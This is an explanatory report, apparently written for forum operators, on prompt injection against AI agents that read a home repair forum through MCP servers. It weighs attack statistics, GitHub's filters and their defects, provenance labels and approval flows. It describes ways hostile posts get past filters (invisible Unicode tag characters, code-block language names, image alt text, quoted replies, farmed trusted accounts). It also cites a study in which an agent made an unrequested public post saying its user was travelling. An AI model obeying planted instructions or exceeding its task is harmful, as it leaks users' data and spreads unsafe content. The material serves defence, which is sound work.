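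Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 came from another model. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened for about 64 percent of requests in the stronger attack, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A question about a boiler is much less likely to trigger the classifier than a coding task, so the 56.87 percent figure is probably a poor guide to how Fable 5.1 would perform on the home repair forum.

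Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices. These obstacles are weaker on a public forum, where an attacker can connect a popular AI application to the forum's server and see exactly what the server's tools return. They can then test a post on their own agent, perhaps hundreds of times, before publishing it. They still won't know which other tools a victim has connected.

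The strongest result is for browser agents. With auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Opus 5 had the same result in 129 scenarios in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the Opus 5 result with OpenAI's admission in December that the problem might never be fully solved.

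The headline overstates the evidence. According to the September card, the attackers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer ones. The zero result shows that auto mode stops attacks developed against Opus 4.7, but not how well it would stop attacks developed against auto mode itself.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. When Maloyan and Namiot instructed their agents never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation, the success rate of attacks that crossed from one server to another fell from 61.3 to 47.2 percent. That is still too high to rely on the instruction as a safeguard.

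They had more success when they restricted the flow of data outside the model:

| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking the flow prevented most attacks, but it also left about a third of previously completed tasks unfinished. Someone who only wants an answer from the forum may not be affected, because that task needs a single server. But a member could no longer have the agent read a repair thread and add the steps to a calendar in the same conversation.

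Maloyan and Namiot also propose that servers sign their messages, so the host can verify where each came from. Signing helps against an impostor server, but it can't by itself identify a hostile post, because the home repair forum's server would sign that post along with all the others. Their full proposal reduced the success rate of attacks through retrieved data from 47.8 to 18.4 percent, but it also requires users to approve data flows between servers, which may explain much of the improvement.

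Filters that look for suspicious text also stop harmless requests. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter on 5,000 samples. The filter runs entirely on local hardware and can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Without its optional review by a language model, it blocked 1.51 percent of harmless samples. If referrals also count as mistakes, the error rate was 11.70 percent.

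The higher figure is the one a user would notice. If the filter checks each of the six calls in a boiler search and makes mistakes independently at that rate, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.883⁶, or about 53 percent. The filter also referred 68.5 percent of all samples to a person, but most of the test samples were attacks, so a real forum would see far fewer referrals.

The audit also gives a reason to distrust published detection rates. Almost two-thirds of the samples were texts inside one of five standard wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to tell attacks from harmless requests. Adding a wrapper to the same texts raised detection from 86.0 to 98.0 percent. A filter could therefore score well partly by recognizing the wrapper, which a hostile post on a real forum wouldn't have.

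Other defences show the same trade-off. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe a system by Jamshidi and colleagues whose full protections reduced task success from 93.5 to 78.4 percent and wrongly blocked 21.6 percent of harmless requests. Another system, MINDGUARD, detected 91.2 percent of attacks with 0.9 percent false alarms. But it needs access to the model's internal calculations, so forums and most makers of AI applications could not add it to a model they use over the internet.

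Gaire and colleagues describe human approval of each call as often the only line of defence, but people who approve dozens of harmless calls tend to stop reading them. Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients and found that some approval windows, including Claude Desktop's, required users to scroll sideways to see a call's full values. An attacker could put stolen data in the hidden part. Approval works better when the host requests it rarely, for instance just before an agent publishes a reply, and shows the full call.

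With Anthropic's auto mode, people no longer make most of these decisions. Its probes check the agent's input and its classifier checks the output, so an attack has to get past both. This seems the most promising approach for ordinary users, and the home repair forum benefits when a member's application has a similar feature. But the forum's operator can't require it or verify that it is on.

### Why one percent is still a problem

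Suppose each hostile post that an agent reads has a 1 percent chance of taking it over. If an agent reads 100 such posts, or 100 agents read one each, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

```text
1 - (1 - 0.01)^100 = 0.634
```

That is about 63 percent. The same formula gives these results for other rates:

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
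|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The calculation assumes that the exposures are independent and have the same chance of success, but in practice they are often related. If a model reliably recognizes one attack, showing it the same post another 99 times adds little risk.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older results in which that model's failure rate was 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would grow from 4.7 percent to about 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100. This estimate is fairly accurate for ten attempts but much too high for 100, probably because some scenarios are far harder to attack than others.

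Even so, repeated attempts made the attacker more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. None of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment.

Small tests can't rule out attack success rates that matter over many exposures. The browser test of Fable 5.1 with auto mode had no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 exposures would be 93 percent. This is why Willison dismisses products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing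 grade" in web security.

For a forum operator, the expected number of successful attacks is often more useful than the chance of at least one. It equals the number of exposures multiplied by the average success rate, and the calculation doesn't assume that attacks succeed independently of each other. One hundred exposures at a 1 percent success rate produce one success on average, even if successes tend to cluster.

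An agent is exposed only when it reads a hostile post. Suppose members of the home repair forum ask their agents 500 questions a day, each agent reads 25 posts per question, and one post in 10,000 is hostile. If the agents chose posts at random, they would read an average of 1.25 hostile posts a day. If 0.1 percent of those exposures led to a hijacking, the forum could expect one hijacked agent every 800 days.

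An attacker won't choose a thread at random, though. If they post in the forum's most popular boiler thread and 200 agents read the post each day, the same success rate means one hijacked agent every five days on average. If moderators remove the post after one day instead of ten, the expected number of hijacked agents falls from two to 0.2.

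## Filtering and marking posts before the agent sees them

Moderators can remove a hostile post only after someone notices it. The forum's MCP server can act sooner because every post an agent reads through MCP passes through it first. The server can clean the text, leave out posts by some authors, or attach information about where each post came from. GitHub has tried all three, and the home repair forum can learn from both its designs and its mistakes.

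### Text that people can't see

GitHub's server cleans the text of issues and pull requests by default before returning it. The source code, which Glama reproduces, applies three filters.

The first filter deletes invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that correspond to English letters but have no visible shape. An attacker can use them to write a sentence that a person can't see but a model may still read. The filter also deletes characters that reverse the direction of text and several that take up no width.

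The second filter keeps HTML tags for headings, lists, tables, links, images and basic formatting. It removes all other tags and most attributes, including those that could make text tiny or transparent.

The third filter removes suspicious text from the opening line of code blocks. In Markdown, a code block opens with a line of three backticks, after which the author can name a programming language. The web page uses this name to colour the code but doesn't display it. In GitHub's example, an attacker replaces the name with a request for a list of the user's private repositories, above a one-line program that prints "Hello, world!". The filter deletes the request and leaves the program. It deletes any text after the backticks that contains a space, exceeds 48 characters or includes unusual punctuation.

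A short instruction with hyphens instead of spaces would therefore get through. The HTML filter keeps an image's alternative text, so an instruction there would also get through, and most readers would see it only if the image failed to load. The filters also damage some honest posts. In the C++ expression `vector<int>`, the HTML filter treats `<int>` as an unknown tag and removes it. The first filter deletes zero-width characters, including one that Persian spelling relies on.

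A more serious limit is that the code does not analyze what the words mean. A post with a plain-English statement that AI assistants should also check the reader's inbox for the boiler's serial number reaches the agent unchanged. The issue in Invariant Labs' demonstration would have got through too. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls filtering by content a "cat-and-mouse game", because attackers rephrase their instructions or split them across several fields.

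Cleaning is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to put instructions where members can see and flag them. The home repair forum's server could go further and build its results from the text the web page displays, so a moderator who opens the thread would read the same words as the agent.

### Filtering by author

When a user switches on GitHub's lockdown mode, the server checks whether the author of each item has push access, which is permission to change the repository's files directly. The check doesn't depend on the item's wording.

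| What the agent requests | What happens if the author lacks push access |
|---|---|
| An issue or pull request in a public repository | The server returns an error |
| Comments, reviews or sub-issues in a public repository | The server leaves out that author's items and returns the rest |
| Anything in a private repository | The server returns it as usual |

The exemption for private repositories assumes that only trusted people write there. That is often true, but a company that copies customers' e-mails into private issues brings in text from strangers.

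It's unclear how much content lockdown mode covers. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows says it covers issues, pull requests, comments, discussions and more. In the introduction to the June 2026 version of the server, GitHub (2026) lists only the operations in the first two rows of the table and doesn't mention tools that search or list issues. Anyone who relies on lockdown mode can test this by searching for an outsider's issue and checking whether its text comes back.

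If a server leaves out posts without telling the agent, a thread can also become misleading. Suppose a veteran on the home repair forum recommends a valve, and a newcomer replies that the manufacturer recalled it last month. If the server drops the reply, the agent sees only the recommendation. The server should at least report how many posts it left out.

### Two defects in lockdown mode

The first defect made lockdown mode too strict. In *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens*, dsyme reported that version 0.32.0 blocked every issue in public repositories, including those by trusted collaborators, when the agent used the kind of limited token that automated workflows receive. To check an author, the server searched the repository's list of collaborators, which only accounts with write or administrator access can see. GitHub returned an empty list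 to other accounts instead of an error, so the server treated every author as lacking push access.

In April 2026, *Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026) proposed looking up the author's own permission level instead. Aikido Intel's *AIKIDO-2026-10715*, a security company's notice, gives 1.0.3 as the first fixed version. The notice also warns that attackers could have used the defect to get past the filter, while kerobbi describes a filter that blocked too much. Kerobbi's account is more convincing because it explains the failure step by step and matches what dsyme observed.

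The new check can fail when the user isn't a collaborator on the repository. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test in which such a user switched on lockdown mode and requested two issues from a public repository. The server returned an error for both, although one issue's author probably had push access, because GitHub denied the user's token access to either author's permission level. kerobbi had expected the check to work with any logged-in user's token. Lockdown mode therefore seems to suit people protecting their own repositories better than people reading someone else's, and most forum visitors are reading a community that someone else runs.

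The second defect was more dangerous. A copy of GitHub's server that accepts web requests can serve many users, and it kept permission information in one cache for all of them. The cache made its checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, which reproduces GitHub's advisory, describes three consequences:

- The server could wrongly judge an outsider's post to be safe and pass it to another user's model.
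- The server mistook every later user for the first one when it checked whether a post was the user's own.
- If the first user's token expired or the user revoked it, the checks failed for everyone until someone restarted the server.

The advisory rates the defect's severity at 6 out of 10. The defect was present from version 0.22.0 until version 1.1.2 fixed it, according to *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. It affected only servers that used both web connections and lockdown mode.

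The home repair forum can avoid the worst of this through its design. Whether an author is an established member doesn't depend on who is reading, so the server can look it up with its own credentials and safely reuse the answer for everyone. Answers that do depend on the reader, such as members' private search results, need separate storage.

The operator should also test the filter with two accounts that have different rights, connecting them in both orders. The test has to confirm both that trusted posts appear and that untrusted posts don't. A filter with the first defect blocks every post, so it would pass a test that only checked for hostile ones.

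### What a strict filter would cost the forum

Suppose established members write 40 percent of the home repair forum's million posts. A filter that allows only their posts hides the other 600,000. An agent that would have read 25 posts about a boiler gets about ten of them.

Many of the missing posts are questions. If newcomers started 80 percent of the forum's 100,000 threads, the agent can't read the opening question in 80,000 of them. It might find an excellent explanation of how to replace a boiler part without learning which boiler the part is for.

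Copying GitHub's other rule, which returns an error when the author of an issue isn't trusted, would be far worse. If that error blocked the whole thread, it would also hide the established members' answers to newcomers:

```text
Posts by established members:                 400,000
Opening posts among them:                      20,000
Replies among them:                           380,000
Replies in threads they started (20%):         76,000
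Posts the agent can still read:                96,000
```

The agent would see less than 10 percent of the forum, assuming established members spread their replies evenly across threads. If the boiler's owner is a newcomer, the agent couldn't read the owner's question.

Filtering posts by the writer's permissions makes more sense on GitHub than on a forum. People with push access to a GitHub project can already change its files, whereas a forum member who joined yesterday may be the only one who has repaired the boiler being discussed. GitHub recommends turning lockdown mode off for workflows that sort new issues, detect spam or plan work, because these need to read what outsiders write.

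### Less drastic filters

GitHub offers a filter with several levels of trust for its agentic workflows, in which an agent works on a repository automatically. The first two columns below show how GitHub's reference guide defines the levels, and the third lists suggested equivalents for the home repair forum.

| Level | What it contains on GitHub | Possible equivalent on the forum |
|---|---|---|
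| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted, whoever wrote them | Guides that moderators have checked |
| Approved | Posts by owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories | Posts by staff and established members |
| Unapproved | Posts by past and first-time contributors | Posts by members with a short record |
| None | Posts by people with no history in the project | Posts by new accounts |
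| Blocked | Posts by users on a block list | Posts by suspended accounts |

Whoever sets up the workflow chooses the lowest level the agent may read. For public repositories the default is "approved", which is almost as strict as lockdown mode. But maintainers can raise a single post to that level with a label or, if they enable the feature, a thumbs-up or heart. A thumbs-down from a maintainer overrides these endorsements.

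On the home repair forum, a moderator could release a newcomer's good question with one click. The server could also count an accepted answer as an endorsement, but only if an established member accepted it. Otherwise an attacker could use one account to ask a question and accept a hostile answer posted from another.

A delay would hide far fewer posts than a permanent filter. The server could withhold posts by new accounts until a moderator approves them or 24 hours pass without a complaint. If members write 500 posts a day and new accounts write 60 percent of them, about 300 posts are waiting at any time, compared with the 600,000 that the strict filter hides. If moderators usually remove hostile posts within a day, they would remove most of them before any agent could read them.

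The delay helps only if someone reads the posts during those 24 hours. An attacker could also publish a harmless post, wait for the delay to end and then edit it, so the server has to treat every edit as a new post. Endorsements should likewise cover only the version that the moderator read.

For most forums, delaying posts briefly and removing flagged ones immediately seems a better starting point than filtering by reputation. Members can still read the newest posts by opening the thread in a browser.

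### Returning the author and status as data

The server can also return a doubtful post along with the reasons for doubt. These are provenance labels, which tell software or readers who or what wrote a piece of content. GitHub's server already includes a field called `author_association`, which had the value `NONE` for the outsider's issue in Classmethod's test. The home repair forum could return a post like this:

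```json
{
  "post_id": 88213,
  "author": "copperpipe",
  "author_role": "member",
  "account_age_days": 3,
  "moderation_status": "not_reviewed",
  "posted_at": "2026-12-02T19:40:00Z",
  "url": "https://forum.example.com/t/4471/6",
  "text": "Close the filling valve and watch the gauge overnight."
}
```

The server fills in the role and status from the forum's database, so an attacker can't change them by writing "I am a moderator" in the post. But members choose their own usernames, and a name like `official_moderator` could mislead a model that gives it more weight than `author_role`.

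These fields help the agent give better answers even when nobody is attacking it. It can tell the boiler's owner that the advice came from a three-day-old account and that no moderator has reviewed it. But the model may still follow a hostile instruction in a post marked `not_reviewed`. The fields are a more reliable safeguard if the host application, which runs outside the model, uses them to decide which tool calls to allow.

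### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft and GitHub have built prototypes of this arrangement. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels that record whether data is trusted and who may read it. The client keeps a combined label for everything in the agent's context and checks it before each tool call. If the agent has read both untrusted and private data, a policy can stop it from posting publicly.

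This would prevent the theft in the GitHub demonstration. When the agent reads the stranger's issue, its context becomes untrusted. When it opens the private repository, its context also becomes private, and the client then blocks it from publishing the pull request. This works even if the attack completely fools the model, because the policy doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The second part of the label can also name the permitted readers. Suppose the boiler's owner asks an agent to summarize one message from the plumber and another from a neighbour. The owner and the plumber may read the first, and the owner and the neighbour may read the second:

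```text
{owner, plumber} ∩ {owner, neighbour} = {owner}
```

Only the owner may read the summary, so the client should ask before sending it to the plumber. Asking protects the neighbour from a careless agent even if there is no attack.

GitHub's server attaches one label to a whole result, even if it contains many items, so a search that finds 19 public issues and one private issue is labelled private. According to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev, once the items are in the agent's context, the agent can copy them anywhere together. Labelling each item separately could lead a client to release a "public" item that had arrived alongside private data.

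On the home repair forum, every public thread would get the same label, "untrusted, public". The label is still useful because the client also tracks what the agent has read from other servers. If the agent has opened the owner's mailbox and then reads a forum thread, the client can block outgoing e-mail, which the forum's server cannot do.

A policy that only guards private data doesn't stop an agent from posting dangerous advice. Microsoft also describes a stricter policy that stops untrusted data from influencing any important action. On a forum, that policy would rule out nearly every automatic reply, since the agent has to read members' posts before answering them.

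Support for the labels is limited so far. Users have to request them from GitHub's server with a special header. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, enforces them only as an experiment and only for some of GitHub's tools. Clients that don't recognize the labels ignore them.

### One agent for public posts, another for private ones

An operator can get some of the same protection without labels by splitting the work between agents. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining repositories automatically, recommends one agent that reads newcomers' issues and can add labels and comments, and another that changes code and can open pull requests. The agent that changes code reads only trusted content. The software blocks any action that the maintainer hasn't listed in advance for that agent.

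The home repair forum's moderators could similarly divide the work between two agents. One would read new public posts and sort them into "boilers", "wiring" or "possible spam", with no access to the staff category. The other would help moderators search the staff category but couldn't read public threads or post replies. Each agent needs its own key, with only the access its task requires.

If the first agent summarizes a hostile post for the second, the attacker's instruction may survive in the summary. It is safer for the first agent to return only a post number and one of the fixed categories. Microsoft's software for building agents supports a related arrangement, in which a separate "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text and the main agent requests specific information from it.

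Even if the forum offers members separate MCP servers for public threads and private messages, a member can connect both to one AI application, and only that application, the host, can keep the conversations separate.

### Who should decide what to trust

The forum has information that a client can't easily get, such as an account's age, whether moderators have warned its owner, and whether a post is waiting for review. What the user asked for and which other tools are connected are available to the client. Model Context Protocol describes risk as a property of the whole session, which suggests that the forum should supply the facts and the client should decide what to do with them.

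GitHub's own systems show how hard it would be for a platform to decide what to trust on everyone's behalf. Its workflow filter gives accepted code the highest level of trust, whoever wrote it, while its MCP labels treat files in public repositories as untrusted because outsiders may have contributed them. The workflow filter also approves everything in a private repository. According to GitHub's documentation for the labels, issue text is untrusted even there, although Microsoft's description of the same labels says that private issues are trusted. A maintainer's acceptance may be enough for an agent that reviews code, but not for one that can also send e-mail.

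As with tool annotations, a client should accept a "trusted" label only if it already trusts the server. It can safely accept an "untrusted" label from any server, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary confirmation. In March 2026, the protocol's contributors were considering several proposals for trust labels, including one by GitHub and OpenAI, and whether to attach labels to individual results as well as to tools. Until they agree on a format, the forum can't rely on ordinary clients to act on its fields, so it needs to withhold flagged and suspended content itself.

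### Earning or stealing trust

Attackers have a reason to pass any test of trust that the server uses. On the home repair forum, someone could copy good answers from another site for a month, become an established member and then publish a hostile post. If the server trusts members after 30 days and 20 posts, an attacker can prepare ten accounts at once and have them all ready after 30 days. Requiring endorsements from several established members slows this down, although the attacker's established accounts can endorse new ones.

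Stealing a trusted account is a quicker way past the filter. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will approve everything posted from it. A forum may have hundreds of established members who haven't logged in for years and use old passwords. The server could suspend an account's trusted status after a long absence or a password reset, until its owner has posted normally for a while.

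An attacker may not need a trusted account, because forum members often quote the post they are answering. A veteran who quotes a hostile instruction and writes "don't do this" under it puts the whole instruction into a trusted post. A filter that checks only the veteran's status will let it through. The server should remove quoted text that comes from posts it can't show the agent, or check the status of the person quoted.

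When moderators discover a hostile account, they also have to deal with its older posts. GitHub's block list overrides every endorsement, so a blocked user's posts stay hidden even if a maintainer once approved them. The home repair forum's server should likewise hide an account's old posts from agents as soon as moderators suspend it, and show them again only after someone has reread them.

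## Letting agents write

Filters on what agents read will miss some hostile posts and don't catch posts that are simply wrong. A read-only agent passes a mistake on to one member, but an agent that can also write can spread it to the other 49,999 members and their agents.

Some kinds of writing are much safer than others, depending on who sees a mistake first and how easily someone can undo it. The table lists them from lowest to highest risk.

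| Form of writing | Who sees a mistake first | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion on a private draft | The author | Reject the suggestion |
| Draft for a person to publish | The member | Discard the draft |
| Post that waits for a moderator | A moderator | Reject the post |
| Direct post | Any reader | Delete it, though copies and e-mail notifications remain |
| Edit or deletion of someone else's work | Any reader, perhaps before the author | Restore the old version, if the forum kept it |
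| Site administration | Every visitor | Depends on the change |

Risk rises most when an agent can post directly instead of waiting for a moderator, because nobody can then stop the text before strangers read it. The order has exceptions, since a moderator may be able to restore a deleted thread in a minute, while nobody can take back a direct post that gives the boiler owner's address and holiday dates.

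### Suggestions on a LessWrong draft

LessWrong lets agents help with unpublished drafts. The author lets anyone with the draft's link edit it, then gives the agent the link, which contains a key. The agent can read the draft, comment on passages, and replace, insert or delete text. Most of the editing calls have a `suggest` mode, which shows the author a change to accept or reject, and an `edit` mode, which makes the change at once. LessWrong tells agents to use `suggest` unless the user has said which mode to use. It documents no call for publishing, so the author has to do that.

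The default mode is only an instruction to the agent. Any person or program with the key can use `edit` mode to rewrite or delete the whole draft. The key also doesn't show who is using it, since callers choose their own `agentName` or leave it out. Pasting the link into an AI application leaves the key in the stored conversation, so the author should change the link's permission back after the review.

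Even in `suggest` mode, LessWrong always applies two kinds of insertion immediately. One is a block of text labelled as the work of an AI model, which is exempt because of the label. The other is a new widget, a small program that runs inside the post. Some deletions, such as removing a displayed equation, don't work as suggestions, and the agent gets an error message with an instruction to use `edit` mode instead. An instruction to ask the author would be safer.

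LessWrong handles simultaneous editing better. An agent has to quote the passage it wants to replace, and the call fails if the quotation no longer matches the text or appears more than once. The agent therefore can't overwrite a sentence the author has just rewritten.

By default, LessWrong also asks agents reviewing a draft to open each source it cites and check that the author represents it accurately. An agent with an editing key therefore reads pages written by strangers, and a hostile page could cause it to change a paragraph in the draft. The author can still catch the change before publishing, but has to reread the whole draft, because a direct edit doesn't leave a suggestion to review.

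### One switch for every write tool in Discourse

Discourse's program has a single switch for writing, `--allow_writes`. It adds every write tool in the selected toolsets, which by default include tools for drafts, posts, private messages and uploads.

This makes it awkward to allow only drafts. The toolset for reading threads also includes the tools for posting in them, so a member who lets an agent read a thread and save a draft reply also gives it `discourse_create_post`. To avoid this, the member could run two copies of the program, one that reads threads with writing off and one with writing on but only the draft tools.

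The switch also adds a tool for sending private messages to usernames or e-mail addresses. If the forum's settings and the sender's permissions allow it, Discourse creates a placeholder account for an unknown address. An agent that has read a member's inbox could then send its contents to someone outside the forum.

Discourse has stronger safeguards for some administrative changes. For example, before an agent updates a group of tags, it has to read the group's current state and return a code computed from it. The program rejects the update if the group has changed since. According to Glama's copy of the documentation, someone could still change the group between the check and the update, so the check isn't a lock. Some updates, such as removing tags, also require explicit confirmation.

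After deleting a tag group, the program tries to read it again and reports success only if the group is gone. If it can't tell whether the deletion worked, it returns an `outcome_unknown` error, which means the agent should not retry. The moderation queue tool requires the agent to check what happened before trying again.

To post a reply with `discourse_create_post`, an agent supplies only a thread number and the text, which can be up to 30,000 characters. Lighter safeguards make some sense here because an unwanted reply usually does less damage than a deleted tag group, but members' agents will post far more often than they reorganize tags. The home repair forum could require the agent to give the number of the last post it read, and refuse the reply if there are newer posts in the thread.

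Discourse tells agents on its own forum to write only when a human explicitly asks for "that exact action". This is a good rule, but a hijacked agent won't follow it.

### Drafting and creating in Stack Overflow Internal

Stack Overflow Internal, a private version of the site for companies, has an MCP server that can create content. Stack Overflow lists prompts that draft a question, an article or a question-and-answer pair for the user to review, and tools with almost the same names that create these items. A user who types `/create_question` gets a draft, but the model can call the `create_question` tool without using that prompt. The host's approval settings may then determine whether anyone reads the text first.

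The overview also mentions editing, but the list of tools doesn't include one for editing or for answering an existing question.

This arrangement is reasonable inside a company. Callers log in with their own accounts, the server records every request, and people can ask a colleague about a strange article. On the home repair forum, where anyone can register, the review should be built into the tool.

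### How a server asks for confirmation

Under the July 2026 revision, a server can pause a tool call to ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this before running a query that would delete data, according to Model Context Protocol.

Suppose the boiler's owner asks HomeHelper to thank the plumber, and HomeHelper calls `create_reply`. The server could respond:

```json
{
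  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "publish_reply": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Publish this reply? \"Closing the valve worked. Thank you!\"",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "publish": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
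            },
            "required": ["publish"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "signed-data-from-the-forum"
  }
}
```

HomeHelper shows the question, and the member can accept, decline or close the window, which counts as cancelling. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires clients such as HomeHelper to make clear which server sent the question. After the member responds, HomeHelper repeats the original call with a new `id`, the member's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. The server publishes the reply only if the action is `accept` and `publish` is true.

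The client sends the reply's text again when it repeats the call, and a faulty client could change the text. To detect this, the server can put a digest of the text and thread number in `requestState`, along with the member's identity and an expiry time, and sign all of it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends these contents but warns that they don't limit an approval to one use. The server also has to record which approvals it has used, or a client could publish the same reply twice.

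Even with a signature, the answer comes through the client and may not come from a person. In the official software kit for Ruby, a handler written by the application's developer answers these questions automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. Some clients don't support these questions, and the server must not send them any. For those clients, the home repair forum should save the reply as a draft.

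The protocol's URL mode gives the forum better evidence that the member approved the reply. The server sends the address of a page on the forum, and HomeHelper asks the member for permission to open it. The member logs in, sees the reply as it will appear and presses "Publish". In this mode, `accept` means only that the member agreed to open the page, so the server checks its own records to see whether the reply was published. It must also check that the person on the page is the member whose agent made the call. Otherwise, an attacker could send their own approval link to somebody else.

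An agent that controls the member's browser could still press the button. For other agents, URL mode seems clearly better for public posts, even though its designers intended it for passwords and payments.

### What people approve

A confirmation page helps only if the member reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. But in a separate experiment, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

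Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A member may be more careful with a reply that will appear under their own name. Anthropic's figures provide some support for this, since users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, and a short reply in plain English is probably closer to a plan than to a computer command.

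But people also approve posts they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, including a public post saying that the user was travelling. On a home repair forum, burglars could use such a post to learn that a house may be empty.

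| How the agent got permission | Approved the travel post when asked | Approved any of the seven extra actions when asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 7 of 34 (21%) | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 13 of 44 (30%) | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance | 15 of 31 (48%) | 67% |

People in the last group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Many then approved what the agent proposed. The group that decided on every action saw the most prompts but approved the smallest share of extra actions, so fatigue doesn't explain the difference well. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The day was simulated, though, so nobody's real house was at risk.

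Once a user chooses "always allow", they get no more approval prompts for that tool. Li, Khabra and colleagues (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026) asked 16 people about their habits, and 13 said they use this option to dismiss prompts. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions with 1,435 tool calls, 291 of which went beyond what the user had originally approved. Permanent approval for the tool flagged none of the 291, because it ignores what a call contains. On the home repair forum, a member who clicks "always allow" for a thank-you note also approves every later reply, in any thread.

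Narrower approvals work better. Li and colleagues built a system that lets people approve, for example, searches in one folder. It flagged 278 of the 291 calls, but it uses a language model to classify each call, which took 4.69 seconds without advance preparation. The home repair forum can use something simpler because its quota is five replies a day, so it can ask for approval of every reply without tiring anybody.

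The forum also shouldn't stop asking for approval after several requests in a row have been approved. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic approval for all of his coding, but still reads each code review Claude writes for him before it goes out. The same check seems right for a forum, where every reply goes to other people.

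### Checking the text on its way out

The server can also check outgoing text for things the member might miss. GitHub's remote server scans the inputs of tool calls for secrets such as access tokens and keys. If it finds one, it blocks the call and may let the user override the block. The scan covers calls that read as well as calls that write, since an agent can put a stolen key into a search query. GitHub first scanned calls involving public repositories and now also scans those involving private ones covered by its Advanced Security product.

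The scan would not have stopped the agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration from leaking the salary and moving plans. GitHub acknowledges that the scan doesn't stop leaks of data that isn't secret in this technical sense.

On the home repair forum, the sensitive details are more likely to be addresses, phone numbers, alarm codes and holiday dates. Software can recognize phone numbers and e-mail addresses fairly easily, but a phrase like "we're away until the 14th" is harder to detect. Blocking every match would also stop a plumber from giving out a business number. The confirmation page should highlight personal details and links so that the member looks at them before pressing "Publish". The forum can refuse any reply that contains an access token or password, since nobody needs to post those.

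The forum could also compare each reply with the member's private messages and hold any reply that repeats a long passage from them. This check should run in the forum's own software, because the MCP server would otherwise need access to the inbox. It would miss paraphrases.

### Proposals that a separate program applies

If the MCP server holds the keys for posting, one bug in it could bypass all of these checks. A safer design lets the agent only propose a post and gives the keys to a separate program. In GitHub's agentic workflows, for example, the agent requests changes and a separate step applies the permitted ones, up to a cap.

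WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes a similar arrangement for MCP. The agent receives an identifier for its request, and a person approves the request in a browser. When the agent checks for the result, the server verifies the approval, carries out the action and marks the approval as used.

On the home repair forum, a reply could go through these steps:

1. HomeHelper calls `create_reply` with the thread number, the text and the number of the last post it read.
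2. The MCP server stores the proposal and returns the address of its confirmation page.
3. The member opens the page, corrects the text if necessary and approves it.
4. A moderator reads the reply and releases it.
5. A publishing program checks the quotas and the member's current rights, then posts the stored text once.

The agent can't change the text after the member approves it, because the publishing program uses the stored copy. If new posts have appeared in the thread since the agent read it, the confirmation page can show them to the member. Someone who takes over the MCP server gets no posting keys but could still fill the queue with proposals.

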